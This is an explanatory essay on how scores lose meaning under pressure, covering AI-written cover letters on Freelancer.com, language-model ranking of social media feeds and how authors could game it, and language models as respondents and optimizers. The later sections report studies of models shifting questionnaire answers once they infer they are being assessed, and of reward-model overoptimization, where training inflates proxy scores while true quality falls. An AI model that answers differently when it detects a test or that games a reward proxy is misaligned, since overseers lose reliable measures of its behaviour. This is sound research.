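Nonsense essays and formatted answers score well because of faults in the scorer. An accurate scorer can also become useless, as happened with application letters on Freelancer.com, a large online labour market where workers apply for each job with a price and a short letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

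Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure how well each letter fitted the job. The model answered nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood its goal. In a small sample, its scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other. A letter almost identical to one the worker had already sent got no credit for tailoring. They also used click records to measure how long workers spent reading the job description and writing the letter, usually under two minutes.

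Before ChatGPT, tailored letters worked as signals in Spence's sense. Workers who took more time wrote more tailored letters and were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers could see the letter but not the time spent on it. They valued a one-standard-deviation improvement in the letter's score as much as a price cut of about $26, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250.

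| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much to employers as one standard deviation in letter score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in chance of five-star completion per extra point of letter score | +1.7 points | 0.0 |
| Change in the same chance when a worker spends twice as long applying | +3.5 points | +3.2 points |

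*The last two rows cover only workers who were hired and are in percentage points. The last row also allows for differences in letter score, price, reputation and country.*

The last row suggests that workers who put effort into an application still tended to do better work, by almost the same margin as before. But employers could no longer identify them from their letters. In April 2023 the site had introduced a tool that writes a tailored letter at the click of a button. Letters from this tool scored 11.9 on average, and among them, those that had taken longer scored lower. Scores were more spread out than before, but the differences between letters no longer helped employers decide whom to hire.

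*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same tool using cover letters for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the study compared workers with and without access, before and after its launch. Using the tool raised the overlap in keywords between letter and job description by 1.3 standard deviations, and workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most. Access may also have improved workers' chances of hearing back from an employer, but this result is fragile.

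Across the market, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and the employer's decision to contact the worker fell by 52 per cent. Employers could not tell which letters were written with the tool, so the correlation also fell for letters written without it, and workers who still wrote their own lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. The decline began in the first month and was larger among experienced employers, who may have noticed sooner that good letters had become common.

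Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT, then simulated it without cover letters to find out who loses when letters no longer signal ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, and without a letter they could not show that they were worth it. Workers who were both very able and expensive lost the most, with 24 per cent fewer jobs. Employers as a group lost nothing, because a 5 per cent fall in wages made up for worse work.

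These losses come from a simulation that assumes letters carry no information. Employers in 2024 still paid something for a better letter, so the actual effects by then were probably smaller. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the first five months after the tool's launch, although different people may have got the jobs.

### Reading accurately and making changes costly

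How accurately a marker reads a text is separate from how hard it is for an author to change the text. Suppose the stakes s in the second section's model are 1, the marker's noise variance is 1, and the difficulty c of faking is 2. The correlation with true quality is then 0.67. If a language model reduces the difficulty of faking to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.24. Switching to a much more accurate marker, with a noise variance of 0.25, still gives a correlation of 0.24.

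In the two studies of Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by counting shared keywords, while Galdin and Silbert used a language model to assess whether a worker had understood the task. Both found that tailoring had become a much weaker predictor of employers' decisions. Reading the letters more carefully would not have preserved the signal, because a machine could write a letter that showed understanding as easily as one that repeated keywords.

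A scorer that reads better helps when it makes the author supply something that is still hard to fake. In a supervised exam, a student has to come up with an argument to satisfy a scorer that can follow one. At home, the student can get an argument from a chatbot in seconds, and the score is then weak evidence about the student. A validation study that compares the scorer with human graders would give the same result for the exam essays and the home essays. Company reports are a mixed case, since executives can easily replace the word "loss" but risk a lawsuit if they change the amount.

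Employers on Freelancer.com turned to the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past work there and cannot be produced in two minutes. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between this score and being contacted rose by 22 per cent. But the score is not necessarily a good substitute for letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible characteristics of workers explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability that letters had once revealed. And about 84 per cent of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the site, so they had no record there.

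## Partisan animosity in social media feeds

People who post on social media usually want an audience, and the platform's ranking algorithm determines how large that audience is. Most feeds rank posts largely by expected engagement (clicks, likes, comments and shares). In the best-developed attempt to rank by a social-science construct instead, researchers rated posts for anti-democratic attitudes and moved the worst ones down the feed. Their main aim was to reduce partisan animosity, or dislike of people who support the opposing party. They call this kind of objective a societal objective function, which translates an established construct into a score that an algorithm can use.

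### From a survey of people to a rating of posts

The construct comes from an American study in which Jan Voelkel and his colleagues tested 25 ways of improving democratic attitudes on about 32,000 people. They measured eight variables by asking participants about themselves. Two members of Jia and colleagues' team turned the definitions of those variables into criteria for rating posts.

| Variable | What the survey asks a person | What a rater looks for in a post |
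|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | How warmly do you feel towards the other party? | Partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Should your party reject election results if it loses? | Support for such practices; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for partisan violence | Is violence justified if the other party wins more seats? | Support for violence; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
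| Support for undemocratic candidates | Would you vote for a candidate of your party who rejects election defeats? | Support for such candidates; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Should the two parties' representatives work together? | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distrust | Can most people be trusted? | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
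| Social distance | Are you comfortable having close friends in the other party? | Terms that increase distrust, distance or hate; emotion or exaggeration; events that damage communities, such as a mass shooting |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Was the other party's president lawfully elected? | One-sided facts, or a political stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration |

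Each post gets 1 to 3 points on each of eight variables, for a total of 8 to 24. The survey did not include emotion or exaggeration, which counts towards all eight ratings. The two raters added it while working out the criteria.

Turning the survey into criteria for rating posts changes the construct. The survey measures a person's attitudes, while the rating describes a text, and people can publish things they don't believe or keep quiet about things they do. The survey also treats distrust of people in general and opposition to cooperation between parties as different attitudes, but the criteria for rating a post on them are identical, so the same words raise both scores. The survey counts someone as biased about facts only if they doubt a fact that favours the other side, but a post earns a point for this variable by taking any political position on a controversial issue, such as arguing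 for or against stricter gun laws.

All eight ratings depend on tone, so an author who chooses a calmer tone lowers most of them at once, much as a job applicant can exaggerate every answer on a questionnaire.

Jia and colleagues then gave the criteria to the language model GPT-4. On 200 posts that they had not used to develop the prompts, the model's total scores had a rank correlation of .75 with the human scores. Agreement on single variables, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was .81 for partisan animosity and .73 for support for violence, but .32 for undemocratic candidates and −.09 for undemocratic practices.

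The human raters gave 99 per cent of the posts a 1, the lowest score, for support for undemocratic practices. A program that always answered 1 would have matched them 99 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-4 matched them 72.5 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that, under the written rule, any post with name-calling or exaggeration gets 2 points, even if it supports nothing undemocratic. The human raters can't have applied that rule literally, because they found these features in far more than 1 per cent of posts, so GPT-4 may have followed the rule more closely than the people who wrote it. Because support for undemocratic practices was so rare, the error barely affected the total score, and the total mostly reflects the other variables.

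### Three experiments with re-ranked feeds

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues showed 1,380 Democrats and Republicans a mock website with 60 real political posts from Facebook. All the feeds drew on the same posts, but the order depended on the group. Participants then rated their feelings towards each party on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those whose feed put the posts that people had rated most anti-democratic at the bottom showed about 5 degrees less animosity (0.25 standard deviations) than those whose feed was ranked by engagement. In a second experiment with 558 people, which used GPT-4's ratings instead, the difference was the same size.

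An ordinary chronological feed lowered animosity by 4.8 degrees compared with the engagement ranking, and Jia and colleagues found no measurable difference between it and any of the feeds based on their construct. A group that saw no feed had the least animosity, 8 degrees below the engagement group. The experiments therefore show that ranking by engagement did harm, but not that a platform needs a model of democratic attitudes to avoid that harm. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that platforms may want to keep some control over what they show.

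The next experiment used people's own feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X in the months before the American presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, sent the political posts to a language model, and rearranged them within a few seconds. The extension made no changes for three days. For the next week, it either moved hostile and anti-democratic posts down the feed, inserted more of them, or left the feed alone.

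People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The uncertainty is large (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), but the two opposite results support each other. Participants are unlikely to have answered to please the researchers, because about three quarters said the extension had not affected their experience and hardly any of the others described what it did.

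*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. Two moved posts up for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The other three added or substituted posts that challenged political stereotypes, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from reliable outlets.

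| | Jia and colleagues, GPT-4 ratings | Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | Stray and colleagues, all five rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 558 | 727 | 9,386 |
| Feed | Mock site, 60 posts | Own feed on X | Own feeds on three platforms |
| Duration | One sitting | One week | Up to six months |
| Comparison | Ranking by engagement | Unchanged feed | Unchanged feed |
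| Result on the thermometer | 5.5 degrees less animosity | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | 1.5 degrees less difference between the parties |

Together, the five rankings reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person with an altered feed was less polarized than 51 per cent of the control group. With a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, that figure would be 60 per cent. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which narrows the gap between their feelings towards the two parties without making anyone friendlier to the other side. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of growth. They add that a platform could apply a new ranking to all its users indefinitely.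 Their extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media mainly on their phones.

Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Trust in people generally rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, one of the few other favourable results.

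The other two experiments show a similar pattern. In the mock feed, no ranking affected support for undemocratic practices. Piccardi and colleagues measured the remaining seven attitudes on the scale, and none changed significantly after they corrected for testing so many. All three experiments improved how people felt about the other party, but none detectably reduced support for violence or for breaking democratic rules. Few people support such things, and a week may be too short to change their minds. But some political scientists doubt that disliking the other party does much to weaken support for democratic norms. If they are right, a designer who picked this construct to protect democracy has mainly improved how partisans feel about each other.

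The experiments have one strength that OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings lacked, which is that the algorithms didn't use the measure of success to rank posts. They ranked posts by a score for the text, while the researchers judged success by asking readers how they felt. The thermometer therefore served as an audit measure.

### Authors who had no reason to adapt

The field experiments were realistic for readers, but they were low-stakes validation because the people writing posts could not have gained anything by writing differently. A senator with a million followers on X would not have noticed that a few hundred of them saw her angrier posts less often. The same was true of the mock feed, where the posts were about two months old when participants read them.

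The extension reduced the number of hostile posts people saw on X by 91 per cent. If a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, an author who lost nine tenths of the audience for a certain kind of post would soon look for another way to write it. Keeping the scoring rule secret would offer limited protection, because platforms show authors how many people saw each post, and a politician's staff can compare the figures for two versions of a post.

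Stray and colleagues expect these incentives to strengthen the effect. They argue that if widely used algorithms favoured constructive posts, journalists, politicians and other prominent authors might write more of them, which would benefit everyone, including people who read on their phones. They cite theoretical work and observations of authors changing what they produce in response to a ranking. Readers might reinforce the change, since related experiments suggest that less polarized people like and share less polarizing posts.

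One can argue the opposite from the same incentives by assuming that authors do whatever is easiest. Changing an opinion or researching a fairer article takes effort, while removing an insult takes seconds, and a chatbot can do it for a thousand posts. Jia and colleagues' prompts are public, so an author could even score several drafts with them and publish the best-scoring one. The score would then no longer distinguish authors who differ in the quality that matters, as with application letters on Freelancer.com.

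Which argument is right depends on how much of the harm comes from tone. Suppose a hostile post does 10 units of harm to relations between the parties, and the new ranking hides it from nine readers in ten. In an experiment where the author does not adapt, the harm falls from 10 units to 1. Now suppose the author softens the wording, keeps the message and gets the whole audience back. If tone caused 6 of the 10 units, the harm is now 4, which is more than in the experiment but much less than before the new ranking. If tone caused only 2 units, the harm is 8, and the ranking has achieved little. The average score of posts in the feed would look equally good in both cases.

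The experiments only hint at the true share. Moving constructive posts up significantly reduced polarization only when the ranking also moved outrage and insults down. This suggests that tone matters, but the difference between the two rankings could be due to chance. On X, people also felt colder towards the other party after using feeds where more of the political posts opposed cooperation between the parties or showed bias about facts. This suggests that content matters too, although people with colder feelings may receive more such posts. A direct test would show readers the original and softened versions of the same posts and compare their feelings afterwards.

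Targeting partisan animosity also risks the damage that Campbell described, in which a target harms the activity itself. Jia and colleagues note that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and that protest is part of politics. A mother whose son died in police custody may write with emotion and call the officers murderers. If the ranking pushes her post down, she loses her audience or learns to write in guarded, impersonal language.

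### What happens if only the tone changes

The prompt that scores support for partisan violence shows how much people could gain by editing their posts. A message that supports violence gets the top score of 3 only if it is also insulting and either emotional or exaggerated. A message that is insulting, or that is emotional or exaggerated, gets 2 points even if it doesn't support violence at all. The prompt defines no score for calm support.

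Take three invented posts from the same county:

- "Those lying rats are stealing our county, and if they get away with it in November, force is the only answer!"
- "If our party loses the county in November, force will be a reasonable response."
- "Those lying rats are wrecking our county!"

The angry threat gets the full 3 points for violence. The insult supports no violence but gets 2 points for its tone. The rules don't cover the calm threat. A model might sensibly give it 3 points anyway because it fits the definition at the top of the prompt, but a model that applies the rules literally could give it 1 because it contains no insults or exclamation mark.

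The other seven prompts add to the difference. On a literal reading, the angry threat scores about 21 points out of 24 and the insult about 18. The calm threat scores between 8 and 14, depending on how the model fills the gaps and whether it identifies a political stance or a cause of insecurity. Even with 3 points for violence and 3 for undemocratic practices, the calm threat would rank as less harmful than the insult, and a feed sorted by these totals would show it first. An author could therefore lower the angry threat's score by 7 to 13 points by changing only its tone.

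Only a test would show how GPT-4 scores these posts, but a designer can easily close this gap. Piccardi and colleagues did so when they moved to X. They asked a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, whether a message expressed each of the eight attitudes, without mentioning name-calling or exaggeration. With that prompt, a calm call for force should count as support for violence.

But their extension moved a post down only if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. In the posts that X recommended, support for undemocratic practices, for violence and for undemocratic candidates tended to occur together. A post that expressed just these three would score 3 and stay where it was. Animosity, distrust, social distance and biased treatment of facts also tended to occur together, and a post that expressed these four would move down even if it supported nothing undemocratic. In practice, a model would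 probably also detect animosity in most calls for violence, which would raise their score to 4. An author who knew the threshold could try to stay below it by writing respectfully about the other side.

The threshold was a reasonable choice for an experiment on polarization, because it selected posts that were hostile in several ways and common enough to matter. Under optimization pressure, it would be better to weight each attitude by its seriousness, so that a clear call for violence alone is enough to move a post down. Calm wording could still mislead the model, but an author would have to disguise the message itself, for example through hints that regular readers understand. That is harder than deleting an insult, and it might also alienate some of the audience.

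Some of the classifiers that Stray and colleagues tested depended on surface features, even before anyone had a reason to exploit them. They dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly responded to the length of a comment, and others, including one for profanity, because they flagged too many constructive posts.

The ranking that added news avoided much of the problem. It chose posts from 95 outlets that two rating organisations considered reliable, balanced them politically, and matched them to each user's interests. It reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, about the same as the 0.042 for the ranking that scored posts for constructive and toxic language. These results don't favour either ranking, but the two would probably respond very differently to pressure, because an author can satisfy a language score by editing a sentence, while a website has to convince outside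 assessors that it is reliable to join the list. However, users of the news ranking reported worse experiences on the platforms, it excludes ordinary people's posts, and listed outlets could become more sensational while relying on their existing reputation.

### Engagement as an indicator

These objectives are meant to replace engagement signals such as likes and shares. Authors can attract both without offering anything of value, for example by asking readers to share a post if they love their country, and a like takes less effort than answering a survey question. Engagement signals can still seem more trustworthy than a survey because they are behavioural indicators.

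Engagement can also be misleading when nobody is gaming it, because some people click and share far more than others. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site to study this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Visitors saw up to ten articles, clicked on one, and could then highlight it, which stood for liking or sharing. Clicks moved an article up the list, and highlights moved it up further. In a first experiment, people preferred articles near the top and articles that matched their own views, and those with extreme views highlighted more often.

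Suppose that 80 of 100 visitors are moderate and highlight 5 per cent of the articles they click on, while 20 have extreme views and highlight 20 per cent. Everyone clicks on one article that matches their views. If only clicks count, extreme articles earn 20 per cent of the popularity points. If a click earns one point and a highlight adds 100, the strongest reward that D'Ignazi and colleagues examined, moderate articles earn 480 points and extreme ones 420. Extreme articles' share of the points rises from 20 to 47 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind or tried to influence the ranking. The extreme articles then move up the list, where moderate visitors are more likely to click on them.

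Personalization strengthens this feedback. If the site keeps separate lists for the left, the centre and the right, the most active people on the left determine much of what moderates on the left see, and the same happens on the right. In a second experiment with human participants, a ranking with strong personalization and a large reward for highlights led to more extreme and more polarized reading than one with neither. The experiment changed both features together, so evidence on their separate effects comes from simulations. The experiment also measured only what people read, not how they felt about each other.

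Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. This is a construct, which the algorithm could measure only through indicators such as comments and shares. A furious argument produces many comments, and a comment count does not distinguish it from a friendly conversation. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that the change can be seen as increasing both the weight of active engagement and the degree of personalization, the same combination as in their second experiment.

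A Stanford-led study, reported by Stanford HAI in August 2026, found that X's "For You" algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest. Piccardi and colleagues' data from 2024 suggest that likes are not the main reason. Their participants liked political posts more often than other posts, but they liked only 4.6 per cent of the hostile and anti-democratic political posts they saw, compared with 5.2 per cent of the remaining political posts. If outrage does well on X, the reason may be other signals, such as replies, or the algorithm may promote political posts in general.

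Replacing engagement rankings does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. In the six-month experiment, the alternative rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Another alternative counts approval only if it comes from both sides. On X, users can write Community Notes that add context to a misleading post, and the system favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. Unlike a rating of tone, this indicator depends on what readers think of the content. One enthusiastic group cannot raise it alone, as it could a count of likes.

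In a simple version, 50 people on the left and 50 on the right rate each note, and the platform publishes it if at least 60 per cent of each group approve. If 45 people on the left and 5 on the right approve a partisan note, recruiting more supporters on the left leaves approval on the right at 10 per cent. To get the note published, a campaign would need 63 more approving accounts that the system places on the right, and each would first have to build a record of rating notes as people on the right do. This takes time, but software can automate much of it, so the protection depends on how well the platform detects false accounts.

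The same rule makes it easier to block a note. If 35 of the 50 people on the right approve of a fair note, 9 more accounts on the right rejecting it would bring that side's approval below 60 per cent. Requiring both sides to agree gives each side a veto, which a coordinated group can use against any correction that embarrasses its party. A designer would need to test promotion and blocking separately, because an indicator can resist one and be vulnerable to the other.

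Stray and colleagues tested a ranking based on this idea, but it used a language model's predictions instead of real people's approval. GPT-4o-mini rated, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post, and the ranking accepted posts that scored at least 3 for both. The team did not systematically check these predictions against people's opinions. Polarization fell slightly under this ranking, but the change was not statistically significant.

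Predicting approval is useful because a new post has no ratings yet and most posts will never get enough of them. But a prediction scores the post's text instead of requiring approval from real opponents, so an author can keep rewording a post until the model predicts that the other side would like it, without persuading anyone there. In the experiment, the researchers chose the sources of the posts in advance, which would limit such attempts. On an open platform, the model's prediction could decide which new posts get a first audience, and ratings from actual Republicans and Democrats could then decide whether that audience grows.

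## Language models as respondents and as optimizers

In the six-month feed experiment, a language model stood in for Republican and Democratic readers. Researchers also give language models questionnaires about the models themselves, usually ones that psychologists wrote for people. A designer who wants an agreeable or conscientious assistant could use such a questionnaire as an indicator, and even train a model to score well on it. Whether this would work depends on what the answers measure before any such training, and on what happens to the score when a model is trained to raise it.

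### Personality questionnaires for language models

*The Personality Trap* (2026) cites several studies in support of the view that personality assessments of language models are valid and reliable, and three that argue against giving models self-report tests at all.

One reason for doubt is that a model's answers change when the prompt makes it obvious that the questions are a test. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from four companies. They varied the number of questions in each prompt and started a new conversation for each one, so the model couldn't see questions from earlier prompts. A personality test is easier to recognize from twenty statements about things like being well prepared than from one. The table gives GPT-4's average scores on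 a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction that most people consider desirable. Job applicants' scores shift the same way, but GPT-4's shift in conscientiousness was about three times as large as the usual gap between applicants and other people. With ten questions per prompt, the average shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for the older Llama 2. Larger and newer models generally shifted more. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are out of date.

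Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models' ability to infer that they are being assessed. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify five random questions as part of a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single question came from a personality survey shifted its answers about as much as asking five questions without saying so. When the researchers reworded every item so that agreement meant less of the trait, the shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54, so a tendency to agree with any statement may explain about half of it but not the rest.

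We cannot assume that the answers to single questions are the honest ones. Four of the five scores in the first column are within 0.35 points of 3, the middle of the scale, but a model with no particular disposition would also score near 3 if it chose neutral answers. A person answering a questionnaire with nothing at stake at least has habits to report. The usual reliability check can't establish honesty either. GPT-4's answers to different items about the same trait were consistent enough by psychologists' standards (a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8), but a respondent who exaggerates every answer would also pass this check.

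### Self-reports compared with behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared self-reports with behavior in 12 models trained to follow instructions. Such training makes a model's self-reports look more like a personality. The trained models gave steadier answers than versions without this training on five of six traits, and their traits correlated with one another much as people's do.

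The models then did tasks adapted from psychological experiments. In a card game that measures risk-taking, a model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some cards earn points and others lose them. In a test of sycophancy, it judges a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Traits should relate to behavior on these tasks as they do in people: those with more self-control take fewer risks, for example, and agreeable people conform more.

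Only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Some of the largest models agreed with the human pattern more often, at 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3-235B, compared with 43 to 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the result for Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, and if none of the 12 models really agreed with the human pattern, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would appear to. Self-reports may still become more informative as models improve, since the figures were higher for these large models. Han and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

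One weakness of the comparison is that, within individual models, self-reports varied only because the researchers changed the system prompt or the amount of randomness, or repeated the question. Self-reports that barely vary can't correlate much with anything, just as test scores predict little among employees who all scored high. A model that describes itself as agreeable might therefore still behave differently from one that doesn't.

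Another experiment by Han and colleagues avoids this problem by changing the self-reports substantially. When a prompt gave models an agreeable persona, they described themselves as much more agreeable, but the effect on sycophancy was small and inconsistent across three wordings of the persona. A persona with strong self-control raised self-reported self-control without detectably changing risk-taking. A developer who used the questionnaire to check the persona would have concluded that it worked, even though behaviour on the task had hardly changed.

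The card game is a behavioural indicator, but for a language model it isn't necessarily harder to fake than the questionnaire. A person who turns over a bad card can lose real money if the experimenter pays out the winnings. A model produces a few words for both the game and the questionnaire, and neither answer has any consequences for it.

### How a reward model learns to score answers

Training a model to raise an indicator usually begins with comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a single number, r, so that the differences between numbers match people's choices. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set out the usual formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

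1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When a reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50 per cent chance that people prefer A. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance is 73 per cent, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88 per cent. If people chose A but the reward model scored B higher, training raises A's score relative to B's. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

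The developer can then use these scores in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. For both methods, researchers measure the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is approximately ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

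In the second section's model, the burden of faking limits how much people exaggerate. Nobody bears such a burden in training. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring answer, whether its score comes from quality or from a flaw in the reward model.

Developers can add an artificial penalty. In reinforcement learning, they usually subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the model's KL divergence from its starting point, which discourages large changes. But the penalty applies to every change, including real improvements. In the fitness example, this would be like fining staff for any change in their scores, whether they had trained or lied.

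### The score that keeps rising and the score that falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens as optimization against a proxy continues. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and recorded both models' scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

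For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. At first the term αd dominates and the score rises. The loss βd² grows faster and eventually overtakes it. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25, and that we measure the gain in standard deviations of the gold score.

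| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing the best of 10 answers achieves 83 per cent of the maximum possible gain. Choosing from 60,000 loses a third of that maximum, even though the proxy score would be higher. For any α and β, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

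Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, R = d(α − β log d), in which the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so this ratio does not make it safer. In this experiment, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score for a given divergence.

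Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly. Heavy-tailed error could produce a fall, but a more likely explanation, according to the paper, is that optimization leads to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. This is the extremal breakdown from the first section. Training directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits such methods well, using GPT-4's judgements as the reference.

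Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage in the 2022 experiment. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much additional data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score that selection could achieve grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By this formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached at about 10,000, and the other half takes another 290,000.

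Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how far to optimize. The KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence is roughly log n − 1, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons can choose from about ten times as many answers. The derivation assumes that the quality of answers is normally distributed, and the experiments used a model's preferences instead of people's, so the rule describes a favourable case.

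### Reward models that make the same mistakes

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble of five reward models is harder to exploit than a single one. They trained all five on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the gold model's choices to imitate disagreement between human raters.

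Suppose four of the five members score a flawed answer 2, and the fifth scores it 7 because it has a weakness that the answer exploits. All five score a sound answer 2.5. The researchers compared three ways of combining such scores.

| Method | Flawed answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The average selects the flawed answer, and the two cautious methods select the sound one. Similarly, in the experiments with noisy labels, the average eventually led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, while the cautious methods did not within the range tested, up to 12,500 answers. For one size of reward model, the ensembles improved on the final gold score of single reward models by about 30 per cent without label noise and about 75 per cent with it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods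 also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from human raters. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, starting from five separately pretrained language models. For summary writing, the 25 largest reward models correctly predicted about 71 per cent of new comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. They would have looked interchangeable in a low-stakes validation. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. Training against one of them increased the disagreement.

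This disagreement makes an ensemble useful. In the same task, answers selected by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 90 per cent for ensembles whose members did not. More independent members gave better protection, as the second section's model predicts. Later research has looked for ways to build ensembles with fewer resources, and *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work on the importance of diverse reward signals.

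Eisenstein and colleagues found that even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors. Training a chatbot to be helpful raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50 per cent, both with the full ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original text. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer figures to get wrong.

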